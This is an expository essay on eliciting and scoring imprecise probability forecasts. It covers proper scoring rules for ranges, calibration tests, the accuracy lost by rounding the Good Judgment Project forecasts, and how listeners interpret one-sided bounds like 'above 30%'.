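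This defence may satisfy philosophers, but it doesn't help someone who collects forecasts and wants to reward honest ranges. Every way of avoiding the theorems relies on a further assumption about how people who forecast in ranges make choices.

### Guarding against the worst case

Researchers usually assume that people judge each report by its worst expected score across their range of probabilities. Suppose a tournament scores point forecasts with the Brier score, and Leo has to give one number.

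| Report | Expected score if the chance is 20% | Expected score if the chance is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Reporting 40% gives Leo the best worst case, 0.24, so he should report the top of his range rather than the middle. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in general, a person who guards against the worst case under the Brier score reports 50% if it is in their range, and otherwise the end of the range nearest to 50%. Such a person will report 60% if they believe "above 60%", and 50% if they believe "above 30%".

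Their forecasts therefore drift towards 50% for reasons unrelated to the weather. A listener also can't tell whether "50%" comes from an exact belief, from "above 30%" or from complete ignorance. Forecasters are drawn to 50% because the Brier score gives that forecast 0.25 whatever happens. Schervish and colleagues describe another strictly proper score under which the safe forecast is about 58%.

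Other decision rules preserve the range. Levi's rule accepts any option that is best under at least one probability in the person's set, so under a strictly proper score it accepts exactly those probabilities as point forecasts. Maximality, which rejects an option only if some alternative beats it under every probability in the set, also accepts every forecast in between. Suppose a coin comes from a factory whose coins land heads either 25% or 75% of the time. Levi's rule accepts only 25% and 75%, while maximality accepts every forecast from 25% to 75%.

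If a collector asks Leo to list every point forecast he would be willing to submit, Leo gains nothing by making the list complete, because the Brier score applies to one forecast at a time.

### Scoring each limit separately

Seidenfeld and colleagues use the worst-case assumption to build a score that does reward honest ranges. They score each limit with the Brier score, adding one point to the lower limit's score if it stays dry and one point to the upper limit's score if it rains.

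For the lower limit, the extra point for dry weather makes the lowest chance of rain in Leo's range, 20%, his worst case whatever limit he gives. He therefore does best by giving 20%, as would any forecaster who put the chance at exactly 20%. His worst expected score is then 0.96, and giving 30% would raise it to 0.97. For the upper limit, his worst case is a 40% chance of rain, so he gives 40%.

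Adding the two scores would undo this, because the one extra point then applies whatever the weather and no longer affects the choice. Leo would give 40% as both limits. Someone who knows nothing about the event would score 2 for an honest "0% to 100%" and 1.5 for "50%", whatever happened.

Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore rank reports by one score and use the other only to break ties. They call this a lexicographic score because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then the next. Either score can come first.

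The ranking works in theory, but it is hard to turn into a payment, because forecasters have to care about the tie-breaking score yet never give up any of the other score to improve it. Nobody treats two sums of money like that. Tossing a coin to decide which score to pay doesn't help, because the average payment is half the sum of the scores, and Leo maximizes that sum by reporting 40% twice. The coin toss might work if he considered each result separately, as people must do for Healy's lists of choices to work.

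The method also depends on forecasters guarding against the worst case, at least when Levi's rule leaves them several options. A forecaster who uses maximality could give any lower limit from 20% to 40%.

### Weighing caution against boldness

In *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, Konek (2023) drops the requirement that a score strictly reward honesty and asks what else a score for ranges could do. For example, training a neural network to produce ranges requires a single score that changes smoothly, which a ranking with tie-breaks can't provide.

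Konek's scores count two kinds of error, accepting bets that lose and passing up bets that would have won. Suppose Leo can buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if it rains, at every price from 0 to 100 cents. With a range of 20% to 40%, he buys below 20 cents, sells above 40 cents and does nothing in between. If it rains, he loses money on every ticket he sold and misses a profit on every ticket he could have bought for more than 20 cents. If it stays dry, he loses money on the tickets he bought and misses a profit on those he could have sold for less than 40 cents.

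The scorer decides how much more a loss counts than a missed profit of the same size. Suppose a loss counts double, and Ida puts the chance of rain at exactly 30%. If a contract that pays $1 when it rains is priced at 10 cents, she should buy it, because buying has an expected penalty of 2 × 0.7 × 10 = 14 and passing has one of 0.3 × 90 = 27. At 25 cents she should pass, because the penalties are 35 for buying and 22.5 for passing. She should buy below about 18 cents and sell above about 46 cents, so her best report is "18% to 46%", although she has an exact number in mind. If losses count five times as much as missed profits, she should report "8% to 68%". If the two count equally, she should report 30% as both limits.

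Konek argues that scores can usefully encourage people to report ranges that differ somewhat from what they believe. Some forecasters fear mistakes so much that their ranges are too wide to be useful, and a score that penalizes missed profits would lead them to report narrower ones. Public health officials might instead want a score that makes experts report more cautiously than they otherwise would.

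The scorer needs to know which way the forecasters lean before choosing the weights. The reports are also harder to interpret. If the scorer knows that Ida has an exact probability in mind, they can work back from "18% to 46%" to 30%. Otherwise, they can't tell how much of the range's width comes from her beliefs and how much from the score.

### Scores tied to a decision

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, score a forecast by what happens to someone who acts on it. They assume that this person guards against the worst case. For example, the town considering flood defences builds them when told that the chance of a flood is 20% to 40%.

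The town would also build if the forecaster said "40%" or "35% to 90%", so all of these reports get the same score. When there is only one decision to make, the score provides little more information than a threshold score would.

A range is more useful when the forecaster doesn't know who will use it. Suppose an investor can buy a 25-cent ticket that pays $1 if there is a flood. Given "20% to 40%", a cautious investor declines, because the ticket may be worth only 20 cents. No single number would get both the town and the investor to act as they do given the range, because it would have to be above 30% for the town and below 25% for the investor.

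Fröhlich and Williamson prove a general version of this. If the true probabilities form a set, and the scorer also judges by the worst case, reporting the whole set never does worse than any other report, and for any other report there is some decision in which the whole set does strictly better. Within a single decision, though, honesty isn't always the only best policy, because for every decision there is some set that the forecaster could replace with a single number from it and score just as well.

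These results suit data whose probabilities actually vary, such as the chance of an illness in several groups of patients. A scorer can score a forecast in each group and take the worst score. The results are harder to apply to a forecaster's private uncertainty about one event, because nobody can observe which probabilities belong in the set.

### Drawing the number at random

Singh and colleagues have the user turn the range into one number at random. The user draws a fraction between 0 and 1 and acts on the number that far up the range. If Leo says "20% to 40%" and the user draws 0.25, the number is 25%. Leo's payment depends on how well the user does, which we can measure in this example by the Brier score of that number. Leo knows how the draw works, but he has to report his range before it happens.

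If Leo knew in advance which fraction the user would draw, he wouldn't need to report his range. With a fraction of 0.5, for instance, "30%" would do as well as "20% to 40%". Singh and colleagues prove that when the fraction is random, only the honest range is best, provided Leo judges his prospects using the same fraction as the user. With a range of 20% to 40%, he must treat the chance of rain as 25% if the user draws 0.25, and as 35% if the user draws 0.75.

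The number from an honest report then always equals the probability Leo uses to judge it, so he can't do better on any draw. The middle column of the table shows his expected scores on this assumption, with every fraction equally likely. The last column shows them if he treats the chance of rain as 30% whatever the draw.

| Report | Chance of rain follows the draw | Chance of rain is always 30% |
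|---|---|---|
| 20–40% | 0.207 | 0.213 |
| 30% | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 20–30% | 0.210 | 0.213 |
| 0–100% | 0.300 | 0.333 |

Once the chance of rain stays fixed, the advantage of honesty disappears. For a range from a to b with midpoint m, the expected score at a fixed probability p is

p(1 − p) + (m − p)² + (b − a)²/12

The last term penalizes width and is smallest when the forecaster gives a single number. For "20% to 40%" it is 0.0033, so "30%" scores better by that amount at every probability in Leo's range. Averaged over the draws, "30%" scores better whether or not it rains.

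The impossibility theorem applies here too. The draw has no effect on the weather, so averaging over it gives an ordinary score for ranges, and no such score can be strictly proper. The method works only because it assumes that Leo's opinion about rain changes with the draw. Singh and colleagues tested the method by simulating a forecaster who believed 40% to 60%, and reporting that range scored best. But the simulation used the same assumption, so it checks only the mathematics, not how people behave.

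Singh and colleagues argue that Leo can't choose between reports on his own, because different probabilities in his range favour different reports, and that the user's weights determine his choice. He could follow an instruction to use those weights, but he has no incentive to. If he instead compares the two reports at each probability in his range, he will always prefer "30%".

The assumption makes more sense for a panel. Suppose one member believes 20% and another believes 40%, and a coin toss decides which member's number the user scores. Each member's payment depends only on their own number, so each should report it honestly. But the user could get the same result by paying each member an ordinary Brier score.

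### Calibration for ranges

Because scores for single events can't make people report honest ranges, a collector might check a whole batch with Höltgen's calibration test, which compares the number of events that happened with the sums of the lower and upper limits. Widening a range lowers the sum of the lower limits or raises the sum of the upper limits, so it can help a forecaster pass but can't cause a failure. A forecaster who only wants to pass should therefore always say "0% to 100%", which can't fail. Checking cloudy and clear days separately would stop errors on one kind of day from cancelling errors on the other, but "0% to 100%" would still pass both checks.

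The check works better when the scorer sets the width. Höltgen suggests turning each point forecast into a range by adding a margin on both sides, with smaller margins for larger batches. With a margin of 5 points, a hundred forecasts of 30% pass if 25 to 35 of the events happen. If the events are independent and the forecasts are right, the batch passes about 77% of the time. With a thousand such forecasts, the scorer can cut the margin to 3 points, and correct forecasts will pass about 96% of the time.

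Fröhlich and Williamson define calibration by comparing the forecaster to an insurer. The user acts on the forecast, and the forecaster insures the resulting losses at the price the forecast implies. The forecast is calibrated if this price exactly covers the losses in the worst case.

Under this definition, a forecast of "0% to 100%" can fail. Suppose a town can spend $10,000 on sandbags that would cut flood damage from $100,000 to $50,000, and the chance of a flood varies between 20% and 40%. A forecast of "20% to 40%" leads the town to buy sandbags. Its worst expected loss is then $10,000 + 0.4 × $50,000 = $30,000, which is what the insurance costs. A forecast of "0% to 100%" also leads the town to buy sandbags, but the insurance costs $60,000, twice what it should. This forecast passes only a weaker test, which requires the price to be high enough but not necessarily fair.

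A good score and good calibration go together for point forecasts but can conflict for ranges. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that the forecast that leads to the best decisions in the worst case may understate the losses that users should expect.

### Ranges for quantities

A range for a quantity doesn't have these problems. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that an event will happen between 2028 and 2040. The standard interval score adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing:

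width + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the range)

Here α, the chance the forecaster gives to a miss, is 0.2, so each year outside the range adds 10 points to the score. The forecast scores 12 if the event happens in 2034 and 12 + 10 × 3 = 42 if it happens in 2043.

This score is proper. Moving the lower limit one year later narrows the range by a year, which removes one penalty point, but it adds 10 if the event happens before the new limit. The move improves the expected score only while the chance of an earlier date is below 10%. Forecasters therefore do best with a lower limit that leaves a 10% chance of an earlier date and an upper limit that leaves a 10% chance of a later one.

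Konek describes how the COVID-19 Forecast Hub used the interval score. Research teams around the world sent the Hub ranges for cases, hospital admissions and deaths. The Hub at first averaged the ranges from all eligible models. By November 2021 it was instead combining the ten models with the best average interval scores over the previous 12 weeks, and giving the better ones more weight.

The impossibility theorems don't apply because the score assumes that each forecaster has exact probabilities for every possible date or number of cases. The two limits follow from those probabilities. A forecaster whose own 10% point could be anywhere from 2026 to 2030 would have the same difficulty as Leo.

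The interval score also doesn't work for ranges of probabilities. With rain counted as 1 and dry weather as 0, a range of "20% to 40%" at the 80% level gets a penalty of 6.2 if it rains and 2.2 if it stays dry, while "0% to 100%" gets 1 either way. Anyone who puts the chance of rain between 10% and 90% does best by saying "0% to 100%".

The score can work for a range that predicts a later forecast. If Tom gives an 80% range for what his forecast will be after a day's reading, a scorer can check the range against his new forecast. But Tom could give a narrow range and then keep his forecast the same whatever he reads. The scorer can prevent this by asking him to predict someone else's later forecast, or the later price in a betting market.

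## How much accuracy coarse forecasts lose

Anyone with a record of point forecasts can round them and measure how much worse they score. The difference estimates how much accuracy listeners lose when forecasters who have a number report only a category. This method avoids scoring ranges that forecasters chose freely, which no score can reward fairly.

### Rounding 3% to "below 10%"

Suppose 100 independent events each have a 3% chance of happening, and a forecaster who knows this says only "below 10%". A listener takes the midpoint and treats each chance as 5%. If three of the events happen, the Brier scores for "3%" add up to 3 × 0.97² + 97 × 0.03² = 2.91, and those for "5%" add up to 2.95, a loss of 0.04, or 1.4%. When the original probability is correct, rounding it raises each forecast's expected score by the square of the change, here 0.02². A listener who used 10% instead of the midpoint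 would be off by 7 percentage points, and the loss would be 0.49, or 17%.

A small loss in score can still be expensive. Suppose each of 100 warehouses has a 3% chance of flooding, and $4,000 of work on a warehouse would prevent $100,000 of flood damage. The work would save $3,000 per warehouse on average, so it isn't worth doing. If a coarse forecast puts the chance at 5%, the work seems to save $5,000, so the owner spends $400,000 to avoid an expected $300,000 of damage.

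Luck can easily hide a loss this small. About 18% of the time, five or more of the 100 events will happen, and "5%" will score better than "3%". The expected loss would reach twice its standard error, a common standard for telling a real difference from chance, only after nearly 1,200 such events.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) ran this test on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. The forecasts came from 1,832 people and covered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would explode a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers moved each forecast to the midpoint of its category, then compared the average Brier score on each question before and after. They compared questions rather than single forecasts because forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong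 together.

The categories match how American intelligence analysts express uncertainty. A phrase like "we judge that" implies only that something is probably true, so it divides the probability scale into two. Low, moderate and high confidence divide it into three. An older official scale had seven equal categories, and the current one has seven that are narrower near 0% and 100%. The table shows how much worse the scores became, first for the median question and then on average across questions. "Superforecasters" is the project's name for its most accurate 2% of forecasters.

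| Categories | All forecasters | Untrained, working alone | Trained, in teams | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 22.1% / 31.4% | 9.9% / 15.0% | 30.1% / 48.6% | 141.7% / 562.0% |
| Three | 7.3% / 11.8% | 3.6% / 5.9% | 11.0% / 17.8% | 54.7% / 236.1% |
| Seven, equal | 1.2% / 1.9% | 0.2% / 0.5% | 2.4% / 3.3% | 10.2% / 40.4% |
| Seven, current official | 0.9% / 0.7% | 0.6% / 0.5% | 0.9% / 0.8% | 1.7% / 6.1% |

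The very large average losses for superforecasters come partly from easy questions. Someone who gives a 2% chance to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding to two categories changes the forecast to 25%, which scores 0.0625, over 150 times as much. A few such questions pull up the average, so the median is a better guide. On the median question superforecasters scored 0.032, and a loss of 142% would raise that to about 0.077, still much better than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by always saying 50%.

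Rounding forecasts to two categories loses far more accuracy than rounding to seven because the loss grows with the square of the distance each forecast moves. Each of two equal categories is 3.5 times as wide as each of seven, so if forecasts were evenly spread and well calibrated, the loss would be about 12 times as large. The actual ratio for all forecasters was higher, probably because many forecasts were close to 0% or 100% and moved a long way.

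The midpoint is also a crude estimate of what a category means, since a listener who knows that analysts usually mean about 5% when they say "remote" would use 5%. Friedman and colleagues' findings held when they replaced each midpoint with the average forecast in its category. In *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), an earlier draft of the study with 764,448 forecasts on 288 questions, this change made the losses smaller for most groups but did not remove them. In that draft, the current official scale worsened scores on 72% of questions, so the losses in the table's last row, though small, are widespread.

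### Extreme probabilities

Rounding superforecasters' forecasts made them less accurate across the whole probability scale, though the loss was largest at the ends. Friedman and colleagues rounded the forecasts into seven equal categories and measured the loss in each. The median loss was 32% for forecasts below 15%, 12% for those from 15% to 28%, 4% for those from 29% to 42%, and 1% around 50%.

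Forecasters as a group lost 1% to 4% of their accuracy to rounding on the median question in the middle five categories. But in the two end categories, rounding improved the median score by 0.5%, and by 7.5% under the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes severely. This is probably because forecasters were overconfident. If a forecaster says 1% for events that happen 5% of the time, rounding the forecast to 7% brings it closer to the truth.

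### Longer horizons

The average forecast was made 76 days before its question closed. The published article reports only that its findings were generally consistent across horizons, but the draft gives figures. The table shows the median loss for forecasts made up to 29 days ahead and for those made at least 83 days ahead. The short-term columns exclude near-certain forecasts made in a question's last two weeks.

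| Categories | All, up to 29 days | All, 83 days or more | Superforecasters, up to 29 days | Superforecasters, 83 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 42.0% | 11.5% | 757.1% | 62.7% |
| Three | 11.7% | 3.3% | 312.3% | 21.0% |
| Seven, equal | 2.6% | 0.7% | 40.7% | 5.6% |
| Seven, current official | 1.0% | 0.9% | 5.8% | 1.3% |

The losses were much smaller at the longer horizon, partly because long-range forecasts score worse to begin with, so the same loss is a smaller percentage. Forecasters also know less about distant events, and their probabilities stay closer to the middle of the scale. Even so, all the long-range losses were too large and consistent to attribute to chance, except the 0.7% loss for all forecasters with seven equal categories.

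### How many categories a forecaster can use

To estimate how finely people can distinguish probabilities, Friedman and colleagues rounded the forecasts on each question into two categories, then three, and so on, until a statistical test no longer found that rounding made the scores worse. This took an average of 6.1 categories per question, and more than seven on 42% of questions. When they ran the same test on each person's forecasts, superforecasters averaged 11.3 categories, which corresponds to steps of about 9 percentage points. In the draft, the average for all 1,714 people tested was 3.8.

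People who had taken a randomly assigned hour of training in probability could use about two thirds of a category more than similar people who had not. Education, numeracy and reasoning style made no clear difference. People who answered more questions could use more categories, but Friedman and colleagues point out that this may be because the test can detect smaller losses when there are more forecasts.

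The count is a minimum because the test stops when it can't detect a loss, and a loss too small to detect may still exist. Rounding a superforecaster's forecasts to the nearest 5 points would raise the expected Brier score by only about 0.0002 if the forecasts were well calibrated, and few records are long enough to show that. This may explain why accounts differ on whether such rounding reduces superforecasters' accuracy. Econlib (2015) quotes the book *Superforecasting*, by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, as saying that superforecasters lost accuracy even when Mellers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 5 points. The research paper behind that claim reports a significant loss for superforecasters only once the rounding reached 10 points, and for other forecasters only once it reached 33.

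Rounding can also leave a score unchanged when the finer distinctions are partly real. Suppose a forecaster says 32% for half of a set of events and 38% for the other half, and a scorer rounds them all to 35%.

- If the events happen 32% and 38% of the time, rounding worsens the average score by 0.0009.
- If both halves happen 35% of the time, the distinction was noise and rounding improves the score by 0.0009.
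- If they happen 33.5% and 36.5% of the time, rounding changes nothing, although the forecaster was right that the second half was more likely.

In the third case, the forecaster exaggerated a real difference. The best correction would be to move both numbers halfway towards 35%, which keeps the information that rounding loses.

### Ranges that people choose themselves

The study measured how much accuracy is lost by using preset categories, and none of its participants gave a range. Someone who believes 30% and says "20% to 40%" loses nothing if the listener takes the midpoint. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives a 20-point range has an expected loss of at most 0.01 per forecast, which occurs when their number is at one end. A directional forecast can lose much more. If someone who believes 35% says "above 30%" and the listener uses the midpoint, 65%, the expected loss is 0.09, almost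 as much as a superforecaster's average score of 0.093.

The method also assumes that people start with a number. Friedman and colleagues argue that an analyst who chooses a phrase from an official scale must already have decided where the probability lies. People with imprecise beliefs, like many of those in the American dementia survey, may not have done so, and any range they gave would not be a rounded version of a more precise estimate. Asking them for a single number might make them think more carefully or might only produce an arbitrary guess, and rounding old forecasts can't show which.

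A randomised experiment could test whether asking for ranges changes forecasters' judgements. Researchers would ask half of the forecasters for single numbers and the other half for ranges on the same questions, then ask the second group for numbers too and compare the two sets. Friedman and colleagues explain that the project did not randomise formats, and that doing so would have made scoring difficult because nobody can tell whether "high confidence" means 70% or 90%. Asking the second group for numbers afterwards would avoid this problem. None of the studies of people or AI models in this section assigned formats at random.

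### AI forecasters

Developers of AI forecasters usually require a single number. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a forecasting system built on a language model that is instructed to distinguish 0.6 from 0.7 and not to answer "uncertain". A single number may still be coarse. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes models that return only a few familiar values, such as 25, 50, 75 and 95, whatever number they start from. A "50%" from such a model is better read as a range. A model limited to four evenly spaced values would be wrong by at least 6.25 points on average for numbers spread evenly from 0 to 100.

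Training can change how a model uses the probability scale. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one language model on 7,076 questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days, rewarding each copy with a different proper scoring rule, and tested them on 965 other questions. Before this training, the model had a Brier score of 0.186, and its probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 11 percentage points on average. Training with the logarithmic score cut these figures to 0.165 and 4 points. The copy trained with a rule that puts most weight on thresholds near 50% improved least, to 0.173 and 10 points.

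That fits the evidence from human forecasters that distinctions near the ends of the scale matter most. The evidence from Turtel and colleagues is thin, though, because their main comparison used one training run per scoring rule and the copies of the model wrote answers of very different lengths. They also compared scoring rules rather than levels of rounding, so their results don't show how many categories a model can use.

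### Questions unlike any that people have scored

On questions about elections, wars and weapons tests, Friedman and colleagues found that the difference between a 6-in-10 chance and a 7-in-10 chance was often real. Many scholars have doubted that anyone can put useful numbers on complicated, one-off events, and Mark Lowenthal asks in his textbook on intelligence what separates those two chances "beyond greater conviction". But each event Friedman and colleagues studied was unique in its details, so uniqueness alone doesn't make precision worthless.

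People who favour ranges can accept this evidence and reply that it shows precision helps only on questions that resolve within months. Such questions usually have past cases to compare with, and forecasters soon learn whether they were right. Neither is true of DiGiovanni's question about pausing AI development. Friedman and colleagues agree that their data can't describe forecasts several years ahead. Coarse forecasts also lose less accuracy at longer horizons, which gives the reply some support. If that trend continues, fine distinctions may add almost no accuracy at ten years.

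The accuracy that coarse forecasts lose may shrink gradually as the horizon lengthens, with no sign of a point at which numbers suddenly stop being informative. *Superforecasting* reports that the best forecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary ones looking 100 days ahead. But this trend was measured over a few months, so it is only weak evidence about forecasts made decades ahead.

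Unreliable numbers are not a reason to round long-range forecasts. Rounding to ten-point categories improves the expected score by only about 0.0008 per forecast if the forecaster's fine distinctions are pure noise, and worsens it by the same amount if they are fully reliable. A forecaster who suspects that their long-range probabilities are too extreme can instead move them towards the rate at which similar events have happened, and still report one number.

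This addresses doubts about whether a probability is 32% or 38%, but DiGiovanni doubts whether it is 30% or 70%. If nobody has skill on such a question, and the events happen half the time whatever people say, a forecaster who guesses 30% or 70% has an expected score of 0.29 and would do better with 50%. Without evidence of skill, the case for giving a number has to rest on the need to act, as in Elga's argument.

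If long-range forecasts were well calibrated and evenly spread, about 120 independent questions that resolve would be enough to detect the accuracy lost by rounding to two categories. Detecting that loss would show that long-range forecasters can do more than pick the likelier side. Detecting the loss from ten-point rounding would take about 3,000 questions.

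## What listeners take a bound to mean

Listeners usually infer much more from "above 30%" than its literal meaning. They guess the forecaster's own estimate, whether the forecaster expects the event to happen, and whether the forecast is rising or falling.

### Guessing the speaker's number

Organisations that publish bounds often mean them literally. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, for example, defines "less than 5%" as anything between 0% and 5%.

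Listeners tend to guess a probability near the stated limit rather than spread their guesses over the whole range. Hohle and Teigen (2018, *More than 50% or Less than 70% Chance*) asked people to estimate the probability behind climate forecasts that gave only one limit. The average estimate was 52.4% for "over 50%", 48.1% for "under 50%" and 57% for "under 70%", while the midpoints of the literal ranges are 75%, 25% and 35%.

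Guessing close to the threshold makes sense if speakers try to be informative, because someone who believed 95% would have said "above 90%". *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) expresses this kind of reasoning as a formula. A listener who hears a statement u considers each possible state of the world w. They multiply how likely w seemed beforehand by how likely the speaker would be to say u if w were true:

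P(w | u) ∝ P(u | w) × P(w)

A listener's interpretation of a bound depends on how they think the speaker chose the words. The table shows what "above 30%" implies if the listener starts by treating every probability as equally likely and speakers name only multiples of 10%.

| Why the speaker said "above 30%" | Chance that their number is below 40% | Average of their possible numbers |
|---|---|---|
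| Someone asked them "above or below 30%?" | 14% | 65% |
| They picked at random among the thresholds below their number | 25% | 58% |
| They name the highest such threshold four times in five, and otherwise a lower one at random | 77% | 42% |

Hohle and Teigen's participants guessed even closer to the threshold. A listener who was sure that speakers always name the nearest multiple of five would guess 52.5% for "over 50%" and 47.5% for "under 50%", which is almost what the participants said. They may instead have kept their estimates close to the number they had just read, as people often do. Neither explanation fits their estimate of 57% for "under 70%", which the word "under" seems to have lowered much further.

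### Reasons for and reasons against

Hohle and Teigen ran three experiments on what else people conclude from "over" and "under". In one, people read forecasts about a shrinking glacier and rising seas. Some saw chances of "over 30%" and "over 50%", and others saw "under 50%" and "under 70%". When asked why the glacier had an "over 30%" chance of shrinking to half its size, people mostly gave reasons for it to melt. Those who read "under 50%" mostly gave reasons for the melting to slow down.

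People also thought "possible" suited the "over" forecasts and "uncertain" suited the "under" forecasts, even though the "under" forecasts had the higher thresholds. They believed that an expert who said "over 50%" expected the event to happen and that one who said "under 70%" did not, but they estimated "under 70%" at 57% and "over 50%" at only 52.4%.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a dock strike next month at 40%, so "above 30%" and "below 50%" are both true. If she tells a shop manager "above 30%", he will probably think of reasons for a strike, such as stalled pay talks, and order extra stock. If she says "below 50%", he will probably think of reasons against one, such as the talks continuing, and wait. The first phrase suggests that the risk is higher than he might have assumed, and the second suggests that it is lower. If he also guesses close to the threshold, he will order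 the stock when he thinks the chance is just over 30% and wait when he thinks it is nearly 50%.

Verbal forecasts have the same effect. Teigen (2025), in *The two faces of probability*, describes asking students about two forecasters. One said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 in October, and the other said it was "not quite certain". Two thirds of one group thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. Another group learned that the price had reached $20, and two thirds of them thought the first forecaster had been more right.

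Wording can also change decisions. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reports an experiment about a patient considering a new migraine treatment. Nearly everyone recommended it when there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only a third did when this was "quite uncertain", though people took both phrases to mean a chance of 30% to 35%. When the chance was given only as a number, 58% recommended it. The wording of a bound may affect decisions less, because a bound gives listeners a number to check their impression against.

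### Why "above" says less than "below"

*Framing of imprecise quantities* (Halberg and Teigen, 2009) reports three studies in which people used lower limits such as "more than", "over" and "minimum" far more often than upper limits such as "less than", "under" and "maximum", and considered them more appropriate in a wide range of contexts. One reason is that larger amounts include smaller ones. If Ann earns $60,000, she has also earned $50,000, so "more than $50,000" describes something she has achieved. "Less than $60,000" sounds like a denial that she earned $60,000.

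News articles show the same pattern for probabilities. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2019), in *The taming of uncertainty*, report Google News counts in which "more than" appears with chances of every size, while "less than" hardly ever appears with chances over 50%.

Listeners can infer less from a lower limit than from an upper one. A forecaster may say "above 30%" only because 30% is the nearest round number. Saying "below 70%" is unusual, so a listener has good reason to think that somebody had suggested a higher figure.

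### Trends, agreement and memory

Hohle and Teigen also found that people can take a single bound as a sign of a trend. People told that the chance of an event is "more than 60%" may expect it to rise, and those told it is "less than 60%" may expect it to fall. *When probabilities change* (Hohle and Teigen, 2019) reports a similar effect for revised forecasts. When an event has become more certain, people expect later forecasts to be more certain still, even if they first think about the reasons for the change.

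Consistent forecasters don't expect their own forecasts to drift in one direction, but listeners might be right to expect further changes in the same direction if they think experts revise their forecasts too slowly.

Bounds can also mislead listeners about whether experts agree. According to Teigen's review, two speakers seem to agree more when both give lower limits or both give upper limits than when one gives each. Two experts who say "above 30%" and "below 50%" may both believe 40%, even though they seem to disagree. If they say "above 30%" and "above 80%", they seem to agree, but their estimates may be 50 points apart.

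People may soon forget whether a forecast said "more than" or "less than". Pearson's (2018) master's thesis, *Investigating single bound probability estimates, motivated reasoning, and motivated memory*, describes two experiments with 101 and 92 Americans. They read forecasts about polar bears and rising temperatures, answered other questions for several minutes, and then tried to recall the forecasts. About half remembered the number, but only 4 of the 101 people in the first experiment remembered whether the polar bear forecast had said "more than" or "less than".

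The recall form had a blank before the word "likely", which may have led people to write only a number, so in the second experiment Pearson also had them pick the original wording from a list. Of the 48 people who had read minutes earlier that the polar bear prediction was "more than 70%" likely to come true, 12 chose "more than" and 30 chose "about", remembering the lower limit as a rough point forecast of 70%. Of the 44 who had read "less than 70%", 28 chose correctly. This fits Halberg and Teigen's finding that listeners learn more from upper limits.

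### Whether ranges cost trust

*The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010) reports three studies in which people read mock intelligence forecasts containing written evidence and a probability, given as either a single number or a range. The format made no substantial difference to how credible people found the source when they judged a forecast before knowing the outcome. When they judged it after learning the outcome, they tended to blame the source less, and trust it more, if it had given a range.

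When listeners give more credit for a range than for a single number, forecasters benefit more than the people they advise. If one forecaster says "30%", another says "20% to 40%" and the event happens, nothing shows that the second was the better judge. A listener who gives the second forecaster more credit is rewarding the width of the range. If a scorer used the range's midpoint, both forecasts would get the same Brier score.

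Other studies suggest that the effect of a range on trust depends on the subject. Teigen reports that people expect precision in medicine but not in political forecasting. In Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc's weather and climate experiments, people trusted ranges more than single-number predictions. The ranges were for quantities such as temperature, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about ranges of probabilities. In Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic's studies of environmental health risks, most people thought a government agency that gave a range was honest and competent.

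A range can also worry people, and changing its width can affect how much they trust the expert who gave it. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, also from the European Food Safety Authority, describes a study in which people worried more about their cancer risk when it was given as a range than as a single number. The effect was stronger for pessimists and for people who read the range as text rather than in a chart. In *Trusting an uncertain forecaster*, Løhre, Teigen and Hohle (2015) found that people trusted an expert who narrowed a range of predicted temperatures more than one who widened it. An expert who widens a range to correct a mistake may therefore lose trust.

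Much less is known about forecasts with one limit. Pearson's participants rated "more than" forecasts higher than "less than" forecasts on a combined measure that Pearson calls "credibility". But in the first experiment, participants rated how certain and pessimistic the scientist was and how severe the situation seemed, so a high rating could mean alarm instead of trust. Teigen points out that researchers don't know whether people trust a forecast with one limit more or less than one with two.

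### Choosing the convenient end

Some listeners who are given a range choose the number in it that suits them. The European guidance reports that in experiments by Dieckmann and colleagues, between 8% and 12% of people thought values near the ends of a range were more likely than those in the middle. In one of Johnson and Slovic's studies, 22% of people focused on the highest value.

Dieckmann's group later found that people's motivations and worldviews affected which parts of a range they thought most likely. Differences in numerical skill and reasoning ability did not explain this. Given a forecast range for sea-level rise, for example, someone who doubts climate change may favour the low end, and someone worried about it the high end. The effect shrank, and in one case disappeared, when people saw a graph showing which values were most likely.

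Someone whose belief is imprecise may have no view on whether 30% is a better figure than 20% or 40%. If they tell the town council that the chance of a flood is 20% to 40%, and flood defences are worth building only if the chance is above 30%, members who want the defences can quote 40% and opponents can quote 20%. If the forecast were 25%, supporters of the defences would have to dispute it.

### Numbers and risky decisions

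Some intelligence officials avoid numerical probabilities because they fear that precise figures will mislead decision makers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this fear in survey experiments with 407 national security officials. Officials who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information than those who received vaguer assessments. If President Kennedy had reacted the same way, "30%" would have made him more cautious about the Bay of Pigs than "a fair chance" did.

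When officials had to estimate the probabilities themselves, giving numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate among them. The researchers think training may correct this.

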